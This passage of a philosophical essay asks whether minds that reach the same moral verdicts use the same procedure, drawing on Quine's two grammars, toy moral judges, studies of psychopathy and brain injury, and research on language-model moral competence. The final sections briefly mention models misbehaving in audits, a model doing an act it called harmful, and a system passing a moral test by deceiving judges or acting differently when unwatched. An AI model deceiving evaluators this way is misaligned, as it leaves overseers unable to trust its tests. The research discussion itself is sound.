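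This kind of evidence often fits more than one procedure. In the 1960s, Saul Sternberg showed people short lists of digits and then asked whether a particular digit had been on the list. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to their response times, as if people were checking the digits one by one. But a mind that checked all the digits at once, but more slowly when there were more of them, could produce the same pattern. *Cognitive Architectures*, a chapter of Michael Dawson's textbook on cognitive psychology, uses Sternberg's experiments to explain why psychologists with the same results can defend rival theories.

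*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* takes a more pessimistic view. It argues that neither response times nor people's reports of their own thinking can help us choose between procedures, unless each kind of state in a procedure corresponds to a kind of brain state. This seems too strong as a claim about ruling procedures out. If each subtraction takes about the same time, no machine that relies on repeated subtraction can solve 600 and 6 faster than 48 and 18, whatever it is made of. (Whether physical facts settle which procedure a brain is running is a separate question.)

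### Quine's two grammars

Philosophers and linguists have had a similar argument about grammar. In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky claimed that speakers of a language know its grammatical rules, although they can't state them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* illustrates an obvious objection with a cyclist. Complicated equations describe how she keeps her balance around a corner, but she doesn't need to know them. Grammatical rules might likewise describe what speakers do without speakers knowing them.

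Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, pressed the objection with an example about Danish schoolboys. Two schools teach English from different grammars that classify exactly the same sentences as correct, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Quine says that both grammars *fit* the behavior of all the boys, meaning that they describe it accurately, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it, since they know its rules and can state them. Both grammars also fit the behavior of native English speakers, most of whom never learned either. Quine therefore asks what it could mean to say that native speakers unconsciously follow one grammar rather than the other.

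In a moral version, one school teaches children never to use a victim, and another teaches them to treat using a victim as an infinite loss. Their graduates agree about every case whose outcome is certain. In those cases the Rule judge fits all the graduates, but it guides only those from the first school. Most people have learned neither formula, so Quine's question applies to them as well.

Quine allowed that the question might have an answer. He said that if native speakers really follow one of the grammars, this must affect what they are disposed to do, beyond which sentences they accept. For example, they might be willing to transform a sentence in some ways and not in others. He thought asking them directly would be useless. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other into A and BC. If linguists don't know what would make one division correct, speakers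 won't know what the linguists are asking.

Chomsky replied that linguists, like other scientists, always have more than one theory that fits the data. Astronomers infer what happens inside the sun from the light that leaves its surface, and nobody concludes that there is no fact about the sun's interior. In his view, linguists can also use evidence from how children learn and from other languages, and they have as much reason as astronomers to believe their best explanation. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a lack of conclusive evidence that there is nothing to discover, but linguists still need evidence of the right kind. Johnson and Lepore (2004) discuss a distinction between a speaker's grammar, the way the speaker represents it, and the physical state that realizes the representation. On this picture, a correct theory of the grammar does not favor any one theory of its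 representation, and a correct theory of the representation does not favor any one theory of the physical state.

The philosopher Gareth Evans came closer to meeting Quine's demand. In *Semantic theory and tacit knowledge* (1981), he imagined a language with ten names, ten predicates and the hundred sentences that combine them. All the sentences containing the name "a" are about John, and all those containing the predicate "F" say that someone is bald. One theory could use a hundred rules, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another could use ten rules for names, ten for predicates and one for combining them. Both theories assign the same meanings to the same sentences. According to Wright (1986), Evans took a speaker's unconscious knowledge to consist of dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, so the right theory has to reflect the causes of those dispositions.

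Under the theory with 21 rules, a single state explains how the speaker understands all ten sentences about John. We would then expect someone who learns what "a" means to understand it with every predicate they know, and someone who forgets it to lose all ten sentences at once. If the speaker has a separate disposition for each sentence, they could gain or lose the sentences one at a time. Learning and forgetting can therefore be evidence for one theory over the other, even though both describe a healthy adult's understanding perfectly.

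The same test separates the Rule judge from the table of 200 stored answers. Damaging one row of the table changes one verdict. But if the Rule judge can no longer detect that an act uses a victim, and treats *u* as 0 in every case, 45 of the 200 verdicts change from "forbidden" to "permitted". These are all the cases in which the act uses a victim and saves more people than it kills.

### Checking for a victim first or last

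The Rule judge's definition doesn't specify which condition to check first. One version could check *u* first and stop if the act uses a victim. Another could first compare *s* with *k* and stop if the act doesn't save more people than it kills. If each check takes one step, the two versions can take different amounts of time on the same act.

| Act | Verdict | Steps if *u* comes first | Steps if the numbers come first |
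|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a victim and saves more than it kills | forbidden | 1 | 2 |
| Uses a victim and doesn't save more than it kills | forbidden | 1 | 1 |
| Uses no victim and saves more than it kills | permitted | 2 | 2 |
| Uses no victim and doesn't save more than it kills | forbidden | 2 | 1 |

Gurevich's definition treats these versions as different algorithms if each check is a separate step, and as one algorithm if the whole judgment is a single step. The order never affects a verdict as long as the judge has complete information and enough time. But suppose two judges each have time for only one check, and permit any act they haven't found a reason to forbid. The judge who checks *u* first still forbids the surgeon to kill one patient to save five, while the judge who compares the numbers first permits it because 5 is greater than 1. If an act kills five people to save one, without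 using anyone, the first judge permits it and the second forbids it. Missing information can also make their verdicts differ. If nobody knows how many people the organs would save, the first judge can still forbid the operation, while the second can't complete the first check.

It would be odd to say that these two versions have different moralities. They consider the same two things, neither of which can make up for the other, and with one more step each would correct its hurried verdict. We don't usually say that people have changed their morality because they judge badly in a rush. Still, someone choosing a judge for an emergency room would want to know the order in which each version considers the two things.

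The difference between the Rule judge and the Infinite-price judge matters more, because it affects what each could easily learn. Suppose experience persuades both that a complete ban on using victims is too strict. The Infinite-price judge can replace infinity with 1,000, which turns it into the Price judge. The Rule judge has no number to lower, so its simplest change is to remove the ban, and it would then let the surgeon operate. Process equivalence can detect this difference too, if the labels include the experience that changed their minds. But the procedures explain why the two judges would change differently, and someone who knew the procedures could predict this before either judge had changed.

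Process equivalence as defined here compares only responses to arguments and facts, so it doesn't cover breakdowns such as a stroke. If both judges lost the ability to do arithmetic, a Rule judge that checks *u* first could still forbid the surgeon's operation, but the Infinite-price judge couldn't reach a verdict on anything, because it reaches all its verdicts by subtraction.

Finer details predict much less. A judge could compare *s* with *k* by subtracting, or by crossing off one person saved for each person killed until one side runs out. Crossing off takes longer when both numbers are large, so a judge who used this method might run out of time in a major disaster. Given enough time, both methods produce the same verdicts, and switching between them wouldn't affect what the judge could learn about victims. If we want to predict how two people's moral views would develop, it therefore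 makes sense to choose a grain that records which considerations they look for and how they combine them, but not how they do the arithmetic.

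## Do people who give the same verdict reach it in the same way?

We can see that two of the toy judges reach the same verdicts differently because their procedures are written down. Psychologists have no written procedure for a person, so they look for people who give ordinary verdicts even though something about them, such as a lack of emotion or a brain injury, suggests that they can't be reaching them in the ordinary way.

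### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves shallow emotions, a lack of remorse and persistent antisocial behavior. Many psychologists think people condemn harming others partly because the thought of it upsets them. If so, psychopaths should either give different verdicts or reach the usual ones in a different way.

In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders in a Dutch psychiatric center, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. Seven dilemmas were "impersonal", such as diverting a runaway trolley with a switch, and 14 were "personal", such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. In a separate stress test, the hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopaths, which fits their diagnosis. Yet all three groups approved of impersonal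 harms more often than personal ones, and their overall approval rates did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.81).

This is weak evidence that the verdicts match. On four of the dilemmas, the psychopaths approved 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the others. In a group of 14, each person accounts for 7 points, and chance alone could easily shift an approval rate of 50% by 25 points, so the study could have missed large differences. The researchers also asked "Would you do it?" rather than "Is it permissible?" *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that people can answer these two questions differently.

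Even a perfect match between group averages would not show actual-case agreement, which is a relation between two minds. In a larger Dutch sample, people approved of the act in 37% of the personal dilemmas on average. If 37% of psychopaths and 37% of other people approve of some act, a psychopath and a non-psychopath picked at random will give the same verdict only about 53% of the time.

Later research did find differences in verdicts. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, pooled data from 4,376 people and found a small but significant link between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgment. The link may be small partly because the usual dilemmas are poor at revealing it. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found an effect after separating judgments about frightening people from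 judgments about injuring them. *Rational, emotional, or both* found that different components of psychopathy predict opposite decisions, so their effects could cancel out in an average.

People can respond alike in standard moral dilemmas for different reasons, as a statistical method called the CNI model illustrates. It assumes that a person follows the consequences with probability C. If not, the person follows the relevant moral norm with probability N. A person who follows neither does nothing with probability I and otherwise acts. Suppose Greta has C = 0.5 and N = 1, while Karl has C = 0, N = 0 and I = 0.5. In a standard dilemma, where killing someone would save more lives, each of them kills half the time. If the killing would save nobody, Greta never does it, but Karl still does it half the time. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review, reports that studies using this model consistently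 find people with more psychopathic traits less sensitive to norms. Several studies also found them less sensitive to consequences, but others did not. Some of their apparent concern for the greater number may therefore be indifference like Karl's.

### What a brain scan can show

In *The Neural Correlates of Moral Decision-Making in Psychopathy* (2009), Glenn, Raine and Schug scanned the brains of 17 people from the community while they judged moral dilemmas. In one, participants had to decide whether to smother a crying baby to keep terrorists from finding a group of townspeople. In emotional dilemmas like this, participants with higher psychopathy scores had less activity in the amygdala, a region that responds to signs of distress in others. A follow-up letter, *Increased DLPFC activity during moral decision-making in psychopathy* (2009), reported that they also had more activity in the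 dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which researchers associate with abstract reasoning and self-control. Psychopathy scores were not significantly related to how often participants approved of the harm.

The letter offers two explanations. People with psychopathic traits may lack the usual emotional signal and instead work out what society considers appropriate, in which case they would reach the same verdicts by a different procedure. Alternatively, the amygdala may contribute little to the verdict, and emotion may mainly motivate people to act on a verdict they have reached. The procedure for judging could then be the same in everyone. Cima and colleagues favor an explanation of this second kind, which is why they say that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

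We can't tell from the scans which of these explanations is right, because they show that a region was active during a judgment, not whether the judgment depended on it. Inferring a mental process from the active region, which critics call "reverse inference", is also risky. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* cites the philosopher Colin Klein's objection that most of the relevant regions take part in many processes. For example, early studies of moral dilemmas linked one network of regions to emotion, but later work suggests that its activity reflects how much detail people are holding in mind. Even a real difference in activity might be a difference at Marr's implementational level and not in the procedure.

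The imaging results are also inconsistent. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*, which pooled imaging studies of moral judgment, empathy and understanding other minds, confirmed the lower activity in the right amygdala but found less activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, not more. This counts against the idea that psychopaths generally compensate by reasoning harder. Glenn and colleagues had 17 participants and called their findings preliminary.

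### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

A brain injury is better evidence than a scan because it can show what happens to a person's verdicts when a region stops working. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) studied six patients with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle of the front of the brain. The patients had largely normal intelligence, but most had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The study used 50 scenarios to compare them with 12 patients whose brain damage was elsewhere and 12 healthy people.

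| Scenarios | Number | Patients' verdicts compared with the other groups' |
|---|---|---|
| Not moral | 18 | no significant difference |
| Impersonal harm | 11 | no significant difference |
| Personal harm, low conflict | 8 | the patients rejected every act, as almost everyone did |
| Personal harm, high conflict | 13 | the patients approved more often in every scenario |

A low-conflict scenario is one on which the comparison groups agreed almost unanimously, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. Smothering a baby to save several people is an example of a high-conflict scenario. In the high-conflict scenarios, the patients' odds of approving were 4.70 times those of healthy people (*p* = 0.05) and 5.38 times those of the other patients (*p* = 0.02). With an odds ratio of 4.70, if a healthy person had a 40% chance of approving, a patient would have a 76% chance.

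Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients rely on explicit norms that survive the injury, such as saving as many people as possible and not harming anyone. Abandoning the baby violates both norms, so the patients agree with everyone else about that case. The norms conflict over smothering the baby, and the patients lack the emotional reaction that would lead many people to refuse. If this is right, the patients also judged the low-conflict cases in an unusual way, but their verdicts on those cases could not have revealed it. The two groups' agreement on these cases is like the agreement between guilt-averse and inequity-averse players when the multiplier is 4.

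The word "utilitarian" in the paper's title is more doubtful. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel showed the dilemmas to five professional philosophers, who thought that only 48% of the personal ones offered a choice between a utilitarian option and one based on duty. This doesn't affect the finding that the patients' verdicts differ, but it makes it harder to say what principle they follow.

The injury may also affect how patients reach a verdict that they share with healthy people. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review, reports that in dilemmas about killing one person to save several, these patients decide faster and sweat less than other people. When a patient and a healthy person both approve of smothering the baby, the healthy person may therefore have overcome a reluctance that the patient hardly felt.

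### Accidents and failed attempts

Autistic adults with above-average intelligence usually pass simple tests of whether they understand that others can hold false beliefs. In *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism*, Moran, Young and colleagues (2011) tested whether they also use this understanding when they judge people. They asked 13 autistic and 15 non-autistic adults to rate acts in 24 short stories from 1 (completely forbidden) to 7 (completely permissible). The stories varied in whether the character expected to cause harm and whether harm occurred. For example, a character who gives someone a poisonous white powder, believing it is sugar, causes harm by accident.

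The autistic participants judged accidental harm more severely (*p* < 0.009), and the groups did not differ reliably on anything else. Moran and colleagues contrast this with a study by Young and others, who gave the same stories to patients with ventromedial damage. Those patients were unusually lenient about failed attempts to cause harm.

| Story | Expected harm | Harm occurred | Autistic adults | Ventromedial patients |
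|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral act | no | no | typical | typical |
| Accident | no | yes | more severe | typical |
| Failed attempt | yes | no | typical | more lenient |
| Intentional harm | yes | yes | typical | typical |

Someone who judges only by what the agent expected and someone who judges only by the outcome will give the same verdict on the neutral and intentional stories, but different verdicts on accidents and failed attempts. Earlier studies of autism had tested only easy distinctions, like the one between neutral and intentional stories, and they found that autistic people told right from wrong as reliably as anyone else.

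Moran and colleagues conclude that their autistic participants gave too little weight to innocent beliefs and, as a result, too much to outcomes. But a general shift of weight from expectations to outcomes should also have made them more lenient about failed attempts, and they weren't. They may have had specific difficulty using an innocent belief as an excuse, or the groups may have been too small to reveal a difference in leniency. The contrast with the brain-injured patients is also less clear than the table suggests, since these patients misjudge accidents as well, according to the review of ventromedial damage.

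The studies of brain injury and autism both bear on extensional sameness, because they found groups that agreed on many cases but disagreed on others. Whatever differed in how the groups judged also changed some of their verdicts. In both studies, the disagreement appeared only because the researchers included cases in which two considerations that usually support the same verdict conflicted.

### Judging under cognitive load

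The best-known theory of how ordinary people reach these verdicts is the dual-process theory, which the psychologist Joshua Greene and his collaborators developed. According to this theory, automatic emotional responses lead people to disapprove of killing one person to save several, while slower, controlled thinking leads them to approve. People who approve of pushing the man off the footbridge must therefore overcome any emotional response they have against it.

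This suggests that people can approve for different reasons. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* notes that approval could result from strong control over an emotional response or from a weak emotional response. There is some evidence for both. People with greater working memory capacity approve more often, and *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists several groups of patients with reduced empathy who also approve more often. Two people who approve for these two reasons would differ intensionally. They might also not be process equivalent, because a vivid description of the victim could change one person's verdict but not the other's.

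In *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008) tested whether approval depends on controlled thinking by having participants judge dilemmas while watching a stream of digits and pressing a key whenever a 5 appeared. If it does, the extra task should make people approve more slowly, less often, or both. The task slowed their approvals but not their refusals, and they approved about as often as they did without it.

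The digits slowed only approvals, which is evidence about the procedure people use. They seem to have interfered with something people need in order to approve but not to refuse. If the digits had slowed every response, they might simply have distracted people from reading.

Attempts to find the same pattern elsewhere have had mixed results. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments* describes several experiments in which load did reduce approval. But when Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, compared 143 people under load with 168 who were not, they found no significant effect on verdicts. They also compared 543 people who had to answer quickly with 559 who had to wait. The first group approved in 48.6% of dilemmas and the second in 45.3%, a difference that was not significant and was in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction.

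Another difficulty is that people often approve right away. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes an experiment in which participants gave the first answer that came to mind and then a considered one. In about 74% of the pairs, both answers were approval, and only about 11% went from refusal to approval. So nearly nine in ten considered approvals matched the person's first answer, with no sign of a slower process correcting a faster one. *Dual processes and moral conflict* found that people under cognitive load still notice that a dilemma involves a conflict, which suggests that concern for the greater number can be automatic too.

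### One process that looks like two

*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* also argues that researchers studying dual-process theory often label each approval "utilitarian" and each refusal "deontological", then treat the labels as descriptions of how people reasoned. This works only if people use just these two kinds of reasoning, each kind always leads to the same verdict, and nobody makes mistakes. If half of a group approves, the group could contain two kinds of reasoner, or one kind whose answers vary by chance.

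Philip Quinlan and Dale Cohen prefer a single-process theory called psychological value theory. According to the theory, people compare how much they value the two options by gathering noisy evidence until it favors one of them strongly enough. They may also start out biased toward one answer. Having to push a man off a bridge moves that starting point closer to refusal, rather than triggering a separate emotional system. Quinlan and Cohen report that the theory accounts for over 90% of the variation in people's choices and response times.

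In a simple version, a person moves along a scale from 0 to 10, refusing on reaching 0 and approving on reaching 10. Iris starts at 5, and each piece of evidence is equally likely to move her one point up or down. Leo starts at 1, close to refusal, but each piece of evidence has a two-thirds chance of moving him up rather than down.

| | Chance of approving | Average steps to approve | Average steps to refuse |
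|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Leo | 50% | 21 | 3 |

Leo refuses quickly and approves slowly, the pattern that dual-process theorists attribute to a fast emotional system and a slow rational one. But he has only one process, with a starting point biased toward refusal. His response times reveal a difference from Iris that his approval rate doesn't, but they don't show that he has two systems. The biased starting point doesn't by itself explain the load experiment, because we would also need to assume some reason why the digits slow only approvals.

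The model also predicts that Iris and Leo will disagree in other cases. If Leo's bias disappears when the act is pulling a switch instead of pushing someone, he will start at 5 and approve about 97% of the time, while Iris will still approve 50% of the time.

### Is there a pure difference of procedure?

None of these studies shows that two people can judge by different procedures and agree on every possible case. Glenn and colleagues' scans of participants with psychopathic traits may seem to come closest to showing this, but the study used only a few dilemmas, and later studies have linked such traits to different verdicts.

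We also have reason to expect large differences in procedure to affect people's verdicts eventually. The Rule judge and the Infinite-price judge agree in every case because the arithmetic guarantees it. Nothing guarantees that someone who judges by a feeling of horror will always agree with someone who applies an explicit rule against killing. A gruesome but harmless act can cause horror without breaking the rule, and a distant killing can break the rule without causing much horror.

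Smaller differences, such as the order in which people consider two facts, could leave every unhurried verdict unchanged. Participants in the load experiment approved about as often with the extra task as without it, but this doesn't demonstrate such a difference. They may have followed the same procedure more slowly, as a computer does when it is busy with another program.

A better test would start with two people who agree on a wide range of cases, including the ones they are most likely to disagree on, and then interfere with a process that only one of them is supposed to need. Suppose both approve of pushing the man, one by overcoming a strong feeling against it and the other because that feeling is weak. If cognitive load repeatedly slowed only the first person's approvals, that would be good evidence that they reach the same verdict in different ways.

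## Do language models that match human verdicts reach them as people do?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give the same moral verdicts as people. They learned from human writing that includes most of the famous moral dilemmas and much commentary on them. When a model answers that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge, it may have weighed what is at stake, or it may be repeating what people usually write about that dilemma.

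### Performance and competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them based on morally relevant considerations. They use the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model merely imitates moral reasoning.

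The group proposes adversarial tests, which are designed to make an imitation fail, and confirmatory tests, which are meant to provide evidence that a model responds to the right considerations. An adversarial test needs cases that the model can't have read about. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the university where co-author Joshua May teaches, mentions an example that uses artificial insemination to create a confusing family tree. Suppose a man donates sperm so that his infertile son can have a child. The son is then the half-brother of the child he raises. This sounds like incest but isn't, and a model that only recognizes familiar patterns might condemn it.

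Haas and colleagues also want testers to vary the details of each case. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, so a competent model should change its verdict when that detail is added. It should not change its verdict if the lie is told on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. Testers need both kinds of change, because a model that forbids everything would give the same verdict on both days, and a model that answers at random would sometimes change its verdict for the party.

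These tests examine a model's verdicts rather than the mechanism behind them, but they can show which properties of a case affect the verdict. These are roughly what Dietrich and List meant by the properties that matter. Moral competence is therefore intensional, but only coarsely, since two minds could respond to the same considerations and combine them in different steps. It also doesn't require a model to reason as people do. Irrelevant details influence people too, so a model that copied the human procedure exactly would copy human mistakes.

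### Biases and distractions

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. People often prefer doing nothing to acting, a tendency called omission bias, and the models showed it more strongly. A second study, with 490 people, found the same thing. It also found that, unlike people, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was worded.

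Suppose a nurse is deciding whether to report a colleague's mistake. She could ask for advice in two ways.

| Adviser | "Should I report it?" | "Should I keep quiet?" |
|---|---|---|
| Favors reporting | yes | no |
| Has an omission bias | no | yes |
| Has a bias toward "no" | no | no |

We can't distinguish an omission bias from a bias toward "no" with the first question alone. An adviser with the second bias tells the nurse not to report the mistake and also not to keep quiet about it, which doesn't help her. The wording of the question gives the nurse no reason to choose differently, so we shouldn't treat it as part of the case to make these answers consistent. We did treat the other pieces of cake on the polite guest's plate as part of the case because they gave the guest a reason to choose differently.

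People share the models' omission bias, so the models differ from them there only in degree. The bias toward "no" is a real departure from how people judge, and the researchers could detect it from the models' answers alone.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories about unrelated events, such as a foul smell, before moral questions. They tested three small models and GPT-4.1, a larger one. When one answer was obviously better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories reduced one small model's probability of choosing it by an average of 30 percentage points. This doesn't clearly distinguish models from people, since some experiments suggest that people are more helpful when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower.

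Shaw and colleagues also used 250 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's behavior. The stories shifted the probabilities of some verdicts by up to 28 points on average, but the moral values that the models cited in their explanations did not vary significantly. The explanations therefore seem to have left out something that affected the verdicts. (The researchers sorted the values into only five broad types, so they could have missed subtler changes.)

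### Noticing what matters

Most tests give a model a short description with the irrelevant details already removed. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can pick out the relevant details themselves. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 and a group of laypeople analyzed 12 published dilemmas. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared pairs of analyses without knowing who had written them. No model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any of the five tasks, and four of them did better at identifying relevant features.

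The researchers then wrote 12 new cases that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. This time three of the six models did significantly worse than laypeople at identifying relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance fell the most. The researchers' estimates imply that judges would prefer its list of features to a layperson's about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second. None of the models did significantly worse than laypeople at explaining why features mattered or at drawing a conclusion.

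This suggests that the models could reason about considerations someone pointed out, but were worse than people at noticing them. However, the evidence is limited. Both experiments compared the best of several human answers to each case with each model's first answer, which favored the humans. In the second experiment, professional philosophers did no better than laypeople, so the judges may not have been measuring moral skill very well.

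Some of the same researchers later reached a more favorable conclusion. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 cases and asked eight newer models to list the relevant features. They then added irrelevant details, unrelated chat histories or the same stories that Shaw and colleagues had used, and compared the new lists with the old ones. The number of features often changed, but their meaning stayed much the same. The philosopher Seth Lazar reports in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that these additions completely confused a much weaker model, so the test can detect at least some failures.

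But this test measures only whether a model's list stays the same, so a model that always overlooked consent could do well on it. A model could also list the right features while something else determines its verdict. The stories that barely affected the lists had changed verdicts in Shaw and colleagues' experiment, though that experiment used different models.

### Grading the reasoning

If matching verdicts are weak evidence of matching procedures, grading the reasoning seems a natural alternative. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) grades the intermediate reasoning that many modern models write out before they answer. An AI judge checked this text against 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. On average, 14 models satisfied 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those for logical reasoning,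 which covers how a model trades off conflicting considerations.

These percentages are hard to interpret. An empty page would satisfy every criterion that describes something to avoid, which may explain part of the gap. Experts wrote essays of about 500 words for a sample of the dilemmas, and those meant to be high quality averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the benchmark underestimates the models. When they asked three leading models to write criteria as the experts had, the models' lists covered 84% to 89% of the experts' points. They also found that 44% of the experts' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own standards. Rewriting these raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3. However, one of the scored models proposed the new wording and another reviewed it. In the criteria-writing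 exercise, even a very small model covered 81% of the experts' points, which suggests that the exercise measures knowledge of what people say about dilemmas more than skill in resolving them.

A more basic problem is that a model's written reasoning may, in Quine's terms, fit its verdict without having guided it. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviews 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. All but one tested verdicts, 52 compared them with a reference standard such as people's answers, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None investigated whether the models' justifications were the basis of their verdicts.

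Some indirect evidence suggests that models often don't reach their verdicts as people do. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a research overview from MINT Lab, describes a study by Samway and colleagues of 640 versions of the trolley problem, in which models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering and more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. In another study, by Nunes and colleagues, the abstract values that two older models endorsed accounted for 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgments of particular cases. The values people endorsed accounted for 17% to 38%, which is more but still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

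### Training on cases and training on reasons

Researchers can retrain a model to see which lessons carry over to new situations, which they can't do with a person. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tried to reduce misbehavior in older Claude models. Training the models on fictional dilemmas like those in one of the tests improved their scores on that test but did not improve their behavior in separate audits.

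Other kinds of training carried over further. Teaching a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated its own misbehavior on the test, although giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma oneself. Training models on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped.

The toy judges illustrate why training on the test can produce misleading agreement. Suppose a developer tries to copy the Rule judge by raising another judge's price for using a victim until the two agree on every test case. If *s* − *k* never exceeds 1,000 in the test, the developer can stop at the Price judge, and its perfect score shows only that the developer adjusted the price to fit the test.

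Matching people on a fixed set of cases is therefore much weaker evidence once a model has been trained on those cases or similar ones. A model that had never seen such cases might match people because it responds to the same considerations, but a model trained on them would match people whether or not it did. This also applies to published dilemmas that happened to be in a model's training data, which may be one reason models did better on the old cases than on the new ones in *Discerning What Matters*.

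The experiment shows that some training produces broader agreement, which matters for extensional sameness whatever the explanation. It does not establish that the models trained on reasons now reason from principles. Advice about many different dilemmas may simply give a model more varied examples to learn from, and the audits are also finite sets of cases.

A model's actions can also differ from its advice, as people's can. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that a model performed an act in a test even though it often called that act harmful when asked about it separately.

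### The moral Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether an interrogator can tell a machine from a person in written conversation. *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (Allen, Varner and Zinser, 2000) considered a version limited to conversations about morality. This version is appealing because people who disagree about ethical theory could still agree on whether a machine had passed.

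Judges might identify a machine because it behaves better than people, so Allen and colleagues suggested a comparative version of the test. Judges read descriptions of what a person and a machine did and decide which acted less morally. The machine passes if the judges don't choose it more often than the person.

A study of GPT-4 shows that the two versions can give different results. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate explanations of why certain acts were right or wrong. Without knowing the source, the participants rated GPT-4's explanations above those written by people on almost every measure. But when asked which explanations came from a computer, they guessed correctly more often than chance.

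GPT-4 passed the comparative version of the test, which measures the quality of its answers, but failed the original version, which measures imitation. Neither result shows whether it shares anyone's morality. A machine can do well on the comparative version by disagreeing with people in ways the judges admire, and it can fail the original because of its vocabulary or the length of its answers, even if its moral views are identical to a person's.

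Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object to using imitation as a standard at all. A system could pass by deceiving the judges, or by reasoning badly in ways that a conversation doesn't expose. They want designers to verify that a system's reasoning is transparent and reliably predicts how it will act. We could do this for the Rule judge by reading its definition, but it is much harder for a language model, whose procedure emerges from training and isn't written down.

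A defender of behavioral tests could reply that these objections apply only to short or careless tests. If a system deceives its judges, it will behave differently when it believes nobody is watching, and if it reasons badly, some variation of the case will expose the error. Suppose a model agreed with a person on every case, however we worded it and whatever distractions we added. Suppose it also responded to every argument as that person would, and acted on its verdicts just as often. It is hard to see why any remaining difference in procedure would matter. Insisting that the model was still a facsimile would resemble the chauvinism that Block warned against in the case of the Martians.

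I think this reply is mostly right about the imagined model. A remaining difference in procedure could affect how the model would fail or respond to further training. Someone who accepts Block's lookup-table argument could also still doubt that the model had any morality of its own. But the difference wouldn't give us reason to distrust the model's advice.

No real model has passed such a test, however, and a model that succeeds on simple comparisons may fail on others. Lazar describes an experiment with 100 "ladders", each made up of seven statements ranked by how strong the reasons are for choosing them. Models comparing statements on the same ladder got the order right about 97% of the time. A model with coherent preferences should also choose a higher statement over an unrelated alternative at least as often as it chooses a lower statement over that alternative. Even the best models scored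 only between 70% and 80% on this test.

Any test covers a limited number of variations, and how far we can generalize from them depends partly on what we believe about the mind's procedure. When a colleague agrees with us about 20 cases, we also know that the colleague has a human brain and grew up among people, which makes agreement on the next case more likely. A language model could have reached the same 20 verdicts in many more ways, so we should be less confident that it will agree with us on the 21st case than that the colleague will.

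## Is there a fact about which procedure a mind is running?

When we say that a colleague and a language model reach a verdict by different procedures, we assume that each runs a particular procedure. For the toy judges this is true by definition. For a brain or a neural network, someone has to decide which physical events count as which steps. Some philosophers have argued that this choice is so unconstrained that everything runs every program.

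### A stone that judges

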